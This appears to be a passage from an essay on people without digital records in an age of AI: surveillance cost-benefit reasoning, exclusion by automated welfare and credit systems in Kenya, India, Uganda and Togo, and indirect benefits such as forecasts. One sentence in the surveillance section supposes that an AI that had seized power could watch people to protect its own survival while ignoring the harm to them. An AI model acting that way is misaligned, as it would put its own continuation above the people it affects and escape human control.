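However, finding a village is only part of governing it. Someone still has to climb the hill to collect a tax or enforce a law, at least until robots can do so cheaply. And the valley kings pursued hill people for their labour and grain. If the irrelevance argument is right and AI makes that labour less valuable, governments will have less to gain from finding such people, even though they will be better at it. Their remaining motives would be interest in the land and fear of what someone there might do.

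### What if one unwatched group could cause a catastrophe?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most far-reaching argument from fear in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is about nuclear weapons, which are hard to make because they need enriched uranium or plutonium. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, a few angry people in each country could have destroyed its cities.

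Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks the world is exposed because governments can't reliably stop every individual from doing something almost everyone abhors, they can't reliably cooperate on global problems, and at least a few people among billions would want to cause mass destruction.

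A city whose police prevent 99 per cent of murders is doing very well, but preventing 99 per cent of attacks that could each kill millions would not be enough. If many people could make weapons for such attacks and a government couldn't control the ingredients, it would have to watch everyone, including people whom digital surveillance would miss because they leave few records.

Bostrom describes a system that might close the gap, in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and human officers would check anything suspicious. He calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output.

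He does not recommend building it now. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that such thorough surveillance could help a despot take and keep power, which would itself be a catastrophe. Restricting materials is often a less drastic option, since a government that controls the supply of plutonium, for example, doesn't need to monitor everyone who lives in isolation.

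The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports the case for watching materials. In 1993 its members bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, where they tested the nerve gas sarin on sheep. Two years later the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The station was far from ordinary surveillance, but the cult had to bring in equipment and chemicals. Australian customs officers fined two members for carrying dangerous chemicals on their flight, but the authorities did not follow that lead far enough.

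AI could weaken this safeguard if it helped people make weapons from ordinary materials. A chemist could also download an open-weight model, run it on their own computer, and work on a weapon without leaving queries on a company's server.

### When is a person worth watching?

A crude rule brings out what the argument depends on. Watch a person for a year if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the person will cause a disaster that year and that watching would prevent it, L is the damage in dollars, and c is the cost of watching. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative.

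Suppose a recluse trained as a microbiologist, has a laboratory in a barn and writes letters about the evils of humanity. If there is a one in ten million chance each year that he will cause $100 billion in damage, watching him is worth up to $10,000 a year. For a member of an isolated people in the Amazon, who has a bow and a cassava garden, a generous estimate of that chance is one in a trillion, which makes watching that person worth up to ten cents a year.

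A system that relied on missing data would treat the recluse and the forest dweller alike, because neither has a social media account. The rule separates them by what each could do. At ten cents each, the world's roughly 10,000 isolated people would together justify spending $1,000 a year, enough for about a dozen sharp satellite images of small areas. Catching illegal miners, for example, is a better reason to photograph those forests than any threat from the inhabitants.

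If each of the 2 billion people who are offline had our recluse's one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster in a given year, we would expect 200 disasters a year, each doing $100 billion in damage. Nothing like that happens, so the average offline person must be far less dangerous than our recluse. If the chance were one in a trillion, we would expect one such disaster every 500 years.

Cheaper monitoring widens the net even if nobody becomes more dangerous:

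| Cost of watching one person for a year | Chance of $100 billion in damage that would justify it |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| $140 (Bostrom's figure) | about 1 in 700 million |
| $1 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 10 cents | 1 in a trillion |

If surveillance cost $10,000 per person a year, a government following the rule would watch only a few people it already suspected. Once the cost fell below ten cents, it would watch every offline person on Earth, for a total of less than $200 million a year.

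But the rule leaves out the harm that watching does. If the cheap system wrongly flagged one offline person in a thousand each year, police would question 2 million innocent people annually, in a population that would produce one disaster every five centuries. With this harm added to the right-hand side, watching must be worth more than c + h, where h is the expected harm to the person from surveillance and false alarms. AI can push c close to zero, but it doesn't reduce h unless it also makes fewer mistakes and the people who receive the alerts behave better. For isolated peoples, a satellite pass does little harm, while a visit to check on them could start an epidemic.

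The rule also gives strange results when the possible damage is enormous. Losing half of world output for a decade would cost roughly $550 trillion, so even a one in a trillion chance would justify spending $550 a year on each forest dweller. That conclusion depends entirely on a probability too small for anyone to measure. People without laboratories, or any contact with people who have them, can't build an engineered virus, so their p is effectively zero, however large L is. If a security service did watch their forest, it would more likely be because outsiders were hiding there. An AI that had seized power could use the same rule with its own survival as L, and might give h no weight.

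Bostrom counts damage to civilisation, but real governments often count damage to themselves. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China who have spent 16 years contesting the seizure of their one and a half acres. More than a dozen cameras surround their house, and police have repeatedly seized family members on their way to petition the government in Beijing. According to criminal charges against the father, the police had spent about $37,000 stopping the family's petitions. With $100 billion at stake, that would make sense only if the family had at least roughly a 1 in 3 million chance of causing the disaster. It makes more sense if L is the embarrassment to local officials. A poor farmer with a land grievance may therefore attract more surveillance than a recluse with a laboratory.

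### Remote places that governments leave alone

Governments have left many gaps in their records, which suggests that they don't fear all of them. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argued in *States and Power in Africa* (2000) that African rulers, before, during and after colonial rule, often made little effort to control thinly populated hinterlands. Projecting power over long distances was expensive, and there was little to tax. After independence, other states mostly respected existing borders, so a government could keep its claim to a region that its police rarely visited.

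Cheap sensing doesn't necessarily change this. The United Nations has used satellites to map Colombia's coca, the plant that cocaine comes from, for more than two decades, and its survey for 2023 found a record 253,000 hectares. The Colombian state has good images, a law against the crop and foreign allies who want it gone, but sending soldiers or offering farmers another living is far harder than finding the fields. India is unusual in that it patrols the sea around North Sentinel Island mainly to keep outsiders away from the Sentinelese.

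Not policing an area is risky too, because armed groups can move in, and residents then have neither the state's surveillance nor its protection. But such groups mostly threaten the people around them, so a government in a distant capital may decide to tolerate them.

Law is the other restraint. Under the standards Human Rights Watch applies, surveillance must be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it, and an independent body must authorise and oversee the surveillance. Monitoring a whole population because a few members might be dangerous would usually be disproportionate. China signed the main treaty behind these standards in 1998 but has not ratified it. Human Rights Watch also thinks that many, and perhaps all, of the practices in Xinjiang violate Chinese law, but that law evidently did not prevent them.

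Courts have had more effect where they are independent. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone location records. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against a programme in Baltimore that photographed most of the city from aeroplanes. People appeared in the images only as dots, but the court reasoned that police could identify them by following the dots to and from their homes. The ruling protected residents whether or not they carried a phone, including those with few digital records.

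Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police in the EU therefore could not lawfully use AI to label someone a likely criminal just for avoiding smartphones. But the act exempts national security, which governments would most likely cite as their reason for watching people they can't otherwise trace.

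## What happens to people without records when AI allocates money and services?

Banks, insurers and welfare offices have to decide what to give people with few records, and software increasingly makes or prepares those decisions. A security service may treat missing data as grounds for suspicion, but these institutions seldom care why it is missing. They can still refuse people or offer them less, even if nobody has anything against them.

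### Where people drop out

An automated decision about a loan, a benefit or an insurance policy usually goes through four steps:

1. The software looks for a record that matches the applicant's ID number, fingerprint or face.
2. A model estimates something the institution can't observe directly, such as her income or her chance of repaying. Its developers trained it on past cases in which they knew the answer.
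3. The software compares the estimate with a cut-off, or uses it to set a price.
4. If the answer is yes, the money goes to a bank account or a phone.

The market trader whose phone is in her cousin's name may fail at the first step because no record matches her. If the lender finds her but has no history to put into the model, she gets no score, and the lender may reject her for that alone. If she has a little history, the model may score her on that, in effect treating her like the average person with equally thin records, even though she may be a much better risk.

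### A good loan that the lender refuses

Suppose a lender pays 3 per cent for its funds, charges 12 per cent, and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults. It needs to get back at least $1.03 for every dollar it lends. If the trader's true chance of defaulting is 5 per cent, the lender can expect

0.95 × 1.12 = 1.064

so she is worth lending to. If missing records lead the model to put her chance of defaulting at 15 per cent, the lender expects

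0.85 × 1.12 = 0.952

and refuses. The cut-off is a default risk of about 8 per cent.

The model may be working correctly. Suppose half the traders without records have a 5 per cent risk and the other half 25 per cent. The model would correctly estimate the group's average risk at 15 per cent, but no trader in the group has that risk. Repayments would help the lender tell the two halves apart. Each loan that our trader repaid would lower the estimate a little, and after eight in a row it would be 7.6 per cent, low enough for a loan, but the lender never makes the first loan. Retraining the model doesn't help, because the new data come only from people who got loans. Lechuga López and Lara, whose Invisibility Hypothesis predicts this kind of exclusion, expect the same loop in insurance, contracts and public programmes.

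The lender could charge more interest. With a 15 per cent risk of default, it would break even at about 21 per cent, but reliable traders would then be paying for the others' defaults, and if some of them turned down the loans, the average risk would rise further. The lender could also start with very small loans and stop lending to anyone who defaults. With $20 loans, eight rounds would cost it about $4.50 for each trader who started, before staff costs. That seems a cheap way to find good customers, unless a rival lender can then take them. All these figures are invented to illustrate how the loop works, and they don't measure how many people are in it.

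### Kenya's health premiums

Kenya uses a model to set health insurance premiums for people without payslips. Its Social Health Authority (SHA), which replaced the old national insurer in October 2024, charges people according to income, but 83 per cent of workers are in the informal economy and have no reliable income records. The authority predicts their income with a *proxy means test*, which uses things that are easier to check, such as a family's roof, toilet and radio. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) describes how reporters obtained the model's list of questions and the survey behind it, then rebuilt the model.

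They found that it overestimated the incomes of poor families and underestimated those of rich ones, as one would expect when the evidence is weak. If two families have the same roof, latrine and phone, but one earns 8,000 shillings and the other 22,000, a model with no other information will predict about 15,000 for both. In the reporters' illustration, a farming couple earn 11,000 shillings after a bad harvest, but the model predicts 18,500. Owning a phone adds 2,970 to the prediction and owning a radio adds 1,234. The premium is a percentage of predicted income, so the couple's is about two-thirds too high.

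Consultants had warned the government before the launch that the survey contained "very few data points from poverty pockets". They proposed adjustments, but when the reporters tested the adjusted version, it still significantly overcharged more than half of poor households. Some households that should have paid the minimum of 300 shillings got bills for 800 or more. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, said the designers could reduce errors for either the poor or the rich, and the government chose the rich. He explained that a poor person who paid too much could appeal, but a rich person who paid too little would never admit it.

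Academics at three universities reviewed the rebuilt model, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The model is still a reconstruction, and the authority has not explained whether it ever adopted the consultants' changes. The authority maintains that its tool is equitable and protects low-income households (Nyambura, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, 2026).

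Far more people have registered with SHA than pay for it. Kahenda's *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums* gives the figures for August 2026, and by November 33.7 million people had registered. Some of those who don't pay could presumably afford to, so the gap doesn't measure how many people are overcharged. But those who can't pay risk a large hospital bill or no treatment. Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) repeats the president's example of a working policy, in which a small-scale farmer paid 840 shillings a month and the scheme covered her 966,000-shilling kidney transplant.

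### India's face checks

In India, most of the trouble comes when people have to prove their identity. The government has given nearly every resident an Aadhaar number linked to their fingerprints, irises and photograph, and many welfare programmes require people to prove that they match their record. The aim is to stop officials and shopkeepers from claiming rations for people who don't exist. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) used large experiments to study stricter biometric checks in India's biggest welfare programme. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million people entitled to benefits lost access at some point.

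Since July 2025, pregnant women, nursing mothers and the parents of small children in India have had to pass a face check to collect take-home rations from village nutrition centres. A woman must first enter a one-time password sent to the phone number on her Aadhaar record. A worker then photographs her, and an app compares the photo with her Aadhaar picture. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand whose Aadhaar picture was eight years old. Her password went to her husband's phone while he was working on a building site in Delhi. She lost her place on the rolls ten weeks after giving birth, which also put her four-year-old son's preschool meals at risk because his records depend on hers.

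By the end of 2025, 27.9 million of 47.3 million eligible people had received rations through the face check. The ministry reported this as 52.7 per cent, though its own counts work out at 59 per cent. Some of the others went without because many centres in Jharkhand had no food to hand out, not because they had failed the check. The South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 97.87 per cent of 43.7 million eligible people had passed and 932,322 had not. In Arunachal Pradesh, a mountainous state on the Chinese border, a quarter of eligible people had not passed. Members of parliament asked how many people had gone without food because of the checks, and the ministry did not answer.

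Part of the improvement may come from removing people who failed. The count of eligible people was 3.6 million lower in June than in December, although the two counts may not cover quite the same groups. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted "100%" on the government dashboard and had told them to replace women who repeatedly failed with women who could pass.

### How deleting people improves the figures

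Something similar seems to have happened in India's rural jobs programme, which guaranteed each rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year. In autumn 2025 the government gave local staff a few weeks to verify every worker against Aadhaar. In a hypothetical village with 100 workers, 80 of whom have passed, staff can raise the completion rate by finding the other 20, many of whom have left to work elsewhere. They can also delete ten of the 20 from the register, which raises the rate from 80 to 89 per cent the same day.

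The number of workers on the rolls in Andhra Pradesh fell by 1.42 million, or 11.4 per cent, in 42 days, according to LibTech India's *MGNREGA Worker Reductions During the Aadhaar e-KYC Rollout* (2025). LibTech, which campaigns for better public services, accepts that some removals were legitimate because people die, move away or are listed twice. But failing to complete the e-KYC check was not a lawful reason for deletion. The rules also required officials to publish a draft list 30 days before deleting anyone, read it out at a village assembly and hear objections. LibTech's fieldworkers found that officials had done none of this. A ministry official quoted in Scroll's *27 lakh MGNREGA workers deleted between October 10 and November 14* said that deletions follow the procedure.

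Andhra Pradesh had moved faster on verification than any other large state and accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the country's deletions over about a month. LibTech concludes that the deadline and the pressure from above did more damage than the check itself, which seems right to me.

A new law replaced the programme on 1 July 2026. LibTech India's *Sharp Fall in Worker Rolls During the Transition from MGNREGA* (2026) shows that the national rolls shrank by another 6.76 million people, from 270 million to 263 million, in the 15 days around the change. About 2.6 million of those people had worked in the previous few years, so this was not just a clean-up of old entries. The published data don't establish why the names disappeared.

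### Uganda's identity card

Uganda shows that people without records can be excluded even without AI. Since 2019, patients at public health centres have had to show their national ID, and older people need it for a cash grant. An investigation led by CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, found that clinics were turning away women without a card. "Many people fall sick and stay home and die," a woman in the north-east told the researchers. The researchers' 2021 report estimated that up to a third of adults had not received a card, according to Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another*.

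The government has since run another mass registration, which ended by February 2026, but The Independent's *Gaps in Uganda's digital ID rollout could exclude people with disabilities* reports that it missed many disabled people. People can still register at government offices in 146 districts. For someone who can't afford the fare to one, better software would make no difference unless officials let it accept other evidence of who she is.

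### Finding poor people in Togo

In Togo, AI helped find poor people the government knew very little about. Lockdowns in spring 2020 stopped many Togolese from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. The government launched Novissi, which sent people about $10 every two weeks by mobile money, and extended it to the rural poor that autumn. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, explain how they helped choose the recipients.

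Aiken and colleagues used other researchers' estimates of wealth, made from satellite images for every 2.4-kilometre square of Togo, to identify the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. Within those cantons, they surveyed nearly 9,000 phone users about their living conditions and trained a model to predict poverty from phone records, such as where people called from and how much they called at night. None of this required internet access. The programme could afford to pay 29 per cent of those who registered, so it paid those the model rated poorest.

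The table gives each method's *exclusion error*, the share of the poorest 29 per cent that the method would miss. The first column covers the 100 cantons, and the second covers a simulated national programme.

| Method | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
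| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test of every household | no data | 37% |

The model clearly beat the geographic plans the government had been considering for the countryside, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. Nationally, a simple rule that favoured farm workers did slightly better than the model. A proxy means test would have done best, though Togo couldn't have visited every household in a pandemic, and the 37 per cent figure assumes a freshly calibrated test. The rural comparison also relied on an imperfect measure of poverty, a proxy means test that captured about half of the variation in household consumption.

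The model also became outdated quickly. When Aiken and colleagues used a survey and phone records that were about 18 months old, the model lost nearly all of its accuracy advantage over geographic targeting.

Everyone in these comparisons had a phone, so the error rates leave out people whom Novissi could not have paid at all. A survey from 2018 and 2019 found that only half of rural adults owned a phone (71 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women). The researchers found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but the check did not cover women without phones. Sharing helped somewhat, because several people could register on one handset with their own SIM cards, but 23 per cent of rural households had no phone.

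Applicants also needed a voter card and had to work through a menu on the phone. Of every 100 registered voters in the eligible cantons, about 40 tried to sign up and 29 succeeded, after four attempts on average. Between one and eight of those 29 had a SIM card with no recent activity, so the model had no data to score. The model picked out 61 per cent of the poorest people who signed up successfully. If poor people did as well as everyone else at the earlier steps, the money reached 13 to 17 of every 100 poor voters. This estimate is rough because the obstacles overlap, but far more people missed out because they never tried to sign up than because of a bad score.

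Novissi's great advantage was speed. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* notes that household tests or community selection may work better when there is more time and data. Novissi's mistakes also did less harm than those in Kenya, because a family it missed was no worse off than before, while an error in Kenya can leave a poor family with a bill it can't pay.

### Offline routes, appeals and village lists

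The most direct remedy is a legal right to receive the service without using the technology. India's Aadhaar Act requires officials to offer another means of identification to a person who has no Aadhaar number. The mother in Jharkhand has a number, so the clause doesn't obviously help her. The European Union's 2024 law on digital identity goes further and bans governments and companies from disadvantaging people who don't use the new identity app. But it requires only that other existing means of identification stay available, and those might be digital too.

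Many formal exceptions solve only part of the problem. The Indian app can match faces without a signal, but this doesn't help someone whose photograph is out of date. A woman who can't travel can nominate someone to collect her food. Since February 2026, pregnant and nursing women have been able to use a voter card or bank passbook instead, once a supervisor approves it. Under official guidance from 2026, nobody in the jobs programme should lose work merely because a check is pending, but LibTech had seen this happen during earlier drives. A government could find out whether its offline route works by publishing how many people used it and how many left with nothing.

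Appeals were supposed to protect poor Kenyans from the model's errors. Lighthouse Reports describes a pregnant woman in Nairobi who asked for a lower premium through the automated appeal line and was refused without a reason. In Andhra Pradesh, workers had 90 days to appeal but didn't know they were off the rolls. An appeal is of little use unless people hear about the decision and can reach, without a smartphone, a human being with the power to change it. Courts are a slow substitute. In 2025 Uganda's High Court accepted that official failings had excluded eligible older people, but ordered no reforms, according to a commentary in The Observer.

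LibTech would reverse the default and keep workers on the rolls until someone has checked their case in the village. This would leave some dead or duplicate entries on the list for longer and misdirect some money. I think that is the better mistake for food and emergency work, because an official can correct a false entry next month but can't undo a woman's hunger in the last months of pregnancy.

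Neighbours often know things that are missing from a model's data, such as whose harvest failed. Kenyan officials and health experts interviewed for *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem* (2026) worried that the proxy means test missed local ideas of who is poor, and the study recommends checking its results with communities. Local selection can also be biased, since a village chief may favour relatives. Agencies can also consult people without giving them a real say. Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about government technology in three American places for *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026). They argue that agencies record public input in forms such as attendance counts and coded feedback, which leave little room for the answer "don't build this". A village that rejected face scans might have its meeting recorded as a successful consultation.

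A government can also stop sorting people and cover everyone. Kenya's president announced in July 2026 that he would replace means-tested university funding with a universal model, and allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports a senator's demand that he do the same for health insurance. Universal coverage removes the score, though not always the identity check, and it costs more. Split equally among everyone who registered, Novissi's $4 million budget would have given each person about $26. Aiken and colleagues calculate that giving larger sums to fewer people would do more good, even if the method for choosing them is inaccurate.

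### The risk of being on record

Enrolling everyone can expose families to control through the same records that get them food. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) has been gathering the states' records of people on food aid into one national database. USDA (2026) says it collects only what it needs to detect fraud and duplicate claims. The privacy group EPIC (2026) calls the database an unprecedented consolidation of personal information and argues that it breaks federal privacy law. Families gave states these details to get help with groceries, and most had no practical way to refuse the transfer.

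In Uganda, people face risks whether or not they enrol for a national ID. Police often question those without one about their nationality, Aparo writes for CIPESA, an African digital rights group. But those who enrol hand their details to a government whose surveillance "continued to expand significantly" in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026). The groups that took the government to court wanted clinics and the grant office to accept other forms of identification, and did not ask the government to enrol everyone (Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative, 2022).

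That approach gives people the service while adding less to the central record. A clinic can accept a voter card and treat the patient, and a nutrition worker who has lived in the village for 20 years knows who is pregnant without checking an app. The state loses some protection against fraud. In parts of Jharkhand, the state currently gets the data even when it provides nothing. Rizwan found women queuing for face scans at centres that had received no food for two months, because workers had warned them that the system would remove anyone who stayed away.

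## Which benefits of AI reach people who do not use it?

Suppose a disease turns the leaves of a farmer's maize yellow. If she asks a chatbot on her phone what is wrong, she gets a *direct* benefit from AI, but she needs a device, a connection and a language the model handles well. If a farm adviser asks the chatbot for her, the benefit is *relayed*, and only the adviser needs those things. If researchers use AI to breed maize that resists the disease, and neighbours share the seed, she gets a *spillover* benefit and may never learn that AI was involved. Offline people miss the direct benefits, but they can still get the other two kinds.

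### Who uses AI directly

Microsoft's estimate is the broadest. It measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, at least once in a given period. The worldwide share was 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. The rows below for earlier periods come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

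| Share using generative AI | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft says the gap is widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio has hardly changed, and in the latest quarter use grew slightly faster proportionally in the South.

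Much of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South reflects older gaps in electricity, internet access and digital skills. Of every 100 people in the South, 89 have electricity, 66 use the internet and 48 have basic digital skills. The South has about 32 AI users for every 100 people with those skills, compared with 39 in the North. This comparison is rough, partly because Microsoft uses internet access to scale up its estimates of AI use, so some of the link between the two comes from the method.

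The estimates start from anonymised usage data on Microsoft's own products, which Misra, Wang and colleagues adjust for phones and other devices to cover 147 economies (*Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). Coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The measure leaves out children and people over 64, and counts someone who asked one question the same as someone who uses AI all day. National averages also hide the difference between a capital city and a village.

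AI companies have more detailed data, but only on their own customers. Anthropic (2026) found that use of its Claude models was converging across US states at a rate that would equalise it in two to five years. Use became less even between countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the 20 countries with the most use per person accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 per cent in the previous edition of Anthropic's report.

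Anthropic attributes most of the difference in AI use between countries to income. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that income did not predict use among middle-income countries, where much of humanity lives. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that these countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, whereas electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries.

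The poorest countries are much further behind. Less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* examines which occupations use AI, but it leaves out low-income countries because there were too few observations from them.

Within countries, men are more likely than women to use AI. Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* cites a World Bank review of 76 studies, which found that adoption in 2025 was about 16 per cent higher among men.

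Language limits people's use of AI, as does the price of mobile data. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that people in Malawi and Laos used AI less than their income and internet access would predict, and attributes this to the small amount of text in their languages available to train models. Better language support seems to help. In South Korea, where people already had fast internet, the share of people using AI rose by 43 per cent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft gives AI's improved Korean as one reason.

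A woman whose nurse uses AI to check her diagnosis counts as a non-user in all of this data. Researchers would have to study the nurse's patients to find out whether the woman benefited.

### Monsoon forecasts by text message

Indian farmers who plant after the first heavy rain of June can lose their seedlings if a dry spell follows. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states a weekly text message forecasting when the lasting rains would reach their area. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the forecasts.

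Farmers can already estimate when the rains will come. In one region at about the latitude of Mumbai, historical averages give a 9 per cent chance that the lasting rains will begin in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who can see that they haven't begun yet should put the chance at 42 per cent, because most of the possible start dates have passed. A forecast is useful to her only if it is more accurate than her own estimate, and the AI weather models could not reliably beat that kind of estimate by themselves more than a week ahead.

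Aitken and colleagues therefore combined two AI models, one from Google and one from the European weather centre, with probabilities calculated from 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records. They scored the combined forecast by the squared difference between each predicted probability and the actual outcome. One week ahead, it was about 15 per cent more accurate than the farmer's own updated estimate. The advantage was smaller for longer-range forecasts but lasted up to four weeks ahead.

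The 2025 monsoon was hard to forecast. It reached the Indian mainland eight days early, on 24 May, then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts sent that summer were roughly 20 per cent more accurate than historical averages. But the messages started too late for some farmers. In seven of the areas, each about 200 kilometres across, the lasting rains had begun before any forecast went out.

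The messages gave probabilities because farmers with the same weather may need to do different things. Suppose planting now earns an extra $60 if the rain continues. A farmer with ordinary seed loses $150 if it stops, so she should plant only if the chance of a dry spell is below

60 / (60 + 150) = 29 per cent

Her neighbour has drought-tolerant seed and would lose only $50, so his threshold is 55 per cent. If the forecast chance is 30 per cent, she should wait and he should plant. A message telling everyone to wait would cost him money.

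The forecasts reached 38 million farmers, but that figure doesn't measure how much richer the farmers became. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports that in telephone surveys in two states, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how many would have changed their plans anyway.

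The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) reviews randomised trials of similar forecasts, which give stronger evidence but have mixed results. In an Indian trial, farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected spent 34 per cent more on their crops before harvest, and those who learned it would be shorter spent less. In Colombia, farmers who received weather and price information saved about $103 each on labour, but the estimate is imprecise. A similar text-message service in the Indian state of Maharashtra seems to have had no effect on what farmers did.

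Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should study farmers' decisions rather than one season's harvest. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed as insurance may harvest less in a wet year, even though buying it was sensible. A single season can indeed mislead, but a changed decision shows only that the forecast mattered to the farmer. Measuring the forecast's value would require following farmers through good and bad years. If 40 per cent of recipients acted on a forecast and gained $5 each on average, it would be worth $2 per recipient, which is a good return on a text message but not enough to lift anyone out of poverty.

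People can pass on a forecast without losing it, unlike a cash payment. A sharecropper whose phone number isn't on the ministry's list can still hear the forecast at a tea stall. A newer service in the state of Telangana adds voice notes and pictures for people who can't read well, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*.

### Flood warnings where few people have smartphones

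Many rivers in poor countries have no gauges, so forecasters lack the records they normally use to predict floods. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024), Nearing and colleagues, a team led by Google researchers, trained a neural network on data from thousands of gauged rivers around the world and tested it on rivers left out of the training data. Its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as an established global system's same-day estimates.

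Five days' warning of a flood gives a family enough time to move with its goats, provided the warning reaches them. In Bihar, a poor and flood-prone Indian state, local volunteers received Google's alerts and passed them on to neighbours who had no smartphone. Google reported in 2022, citing research at Yale University, that communities with a volunteer were 50 per cent more likely to get the alert before the water arrived. Like the figure of 38 million farmers, this measures reach, but it is more useful because it excludes late warnings, which are nearly worthless in a flood.

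The benefit of a forecast is easier to see when money comes with it. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of some 23,000 households along a river in Bangladesh, a few days before a flood peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared them with similar households that missed the payment. Those that received it were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The forecasts came from conventional river models, so this isn't evidence for AI itself, but it suggests how much AI forecasts might help people on rivers that conventional models predict badly. The programme paid through mobile money, so a family without an account would have received at most the warning.

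### A second opinion in the clinic

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with less training than doctors see most patients. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI tested a tool that reads a clinician's electronic notes during a visit and raises a red or yellow flag if something looks wrong. The clinician decides whether to act on a flag. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records.

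Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Their patients didn't need a phone or any knowledge of AI. But when clinic staff followed up, about 4 per cent of patients in each group said they did not feel better. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a rash recover whatever the clinician does, so a study would need many more patients, or much sicker ones, to detect an improvement in health.

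An earlier trial in Malawi, a much poorer country, came closer to measuring one. MacPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough in Malawi*, randomly assigned 1,462 clinic patients to usual care, to HIV testing, or to HIV testing plus a chest X-ray that software read for signs of tuberculosis. Among patients who needed tuberculosis treatment, the median wait was 11 days under usual care and 1 day with the X-ray. Few patients had the disease, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, tuberculosis spreads through the air, so starting treatment ten days sooner matters to patients and also to relatives who never go near the clinic.

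### Vaccines, seed and cheaper goods

Almost all the benefit of some vaccines would go to people other than the recipient. Malaria parasites have to develop inside a mosquito before they can infect another person, and a *transmission-blocking* vaccine would protect the recipient's neighbours by making the recipient produce antibodies that stop this development. Researchers at Oxford used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI for predicting protein shapes, to help work out the structure of a protein that such a vaccine could target. No transmission-blocking vaccine is in general use yet.

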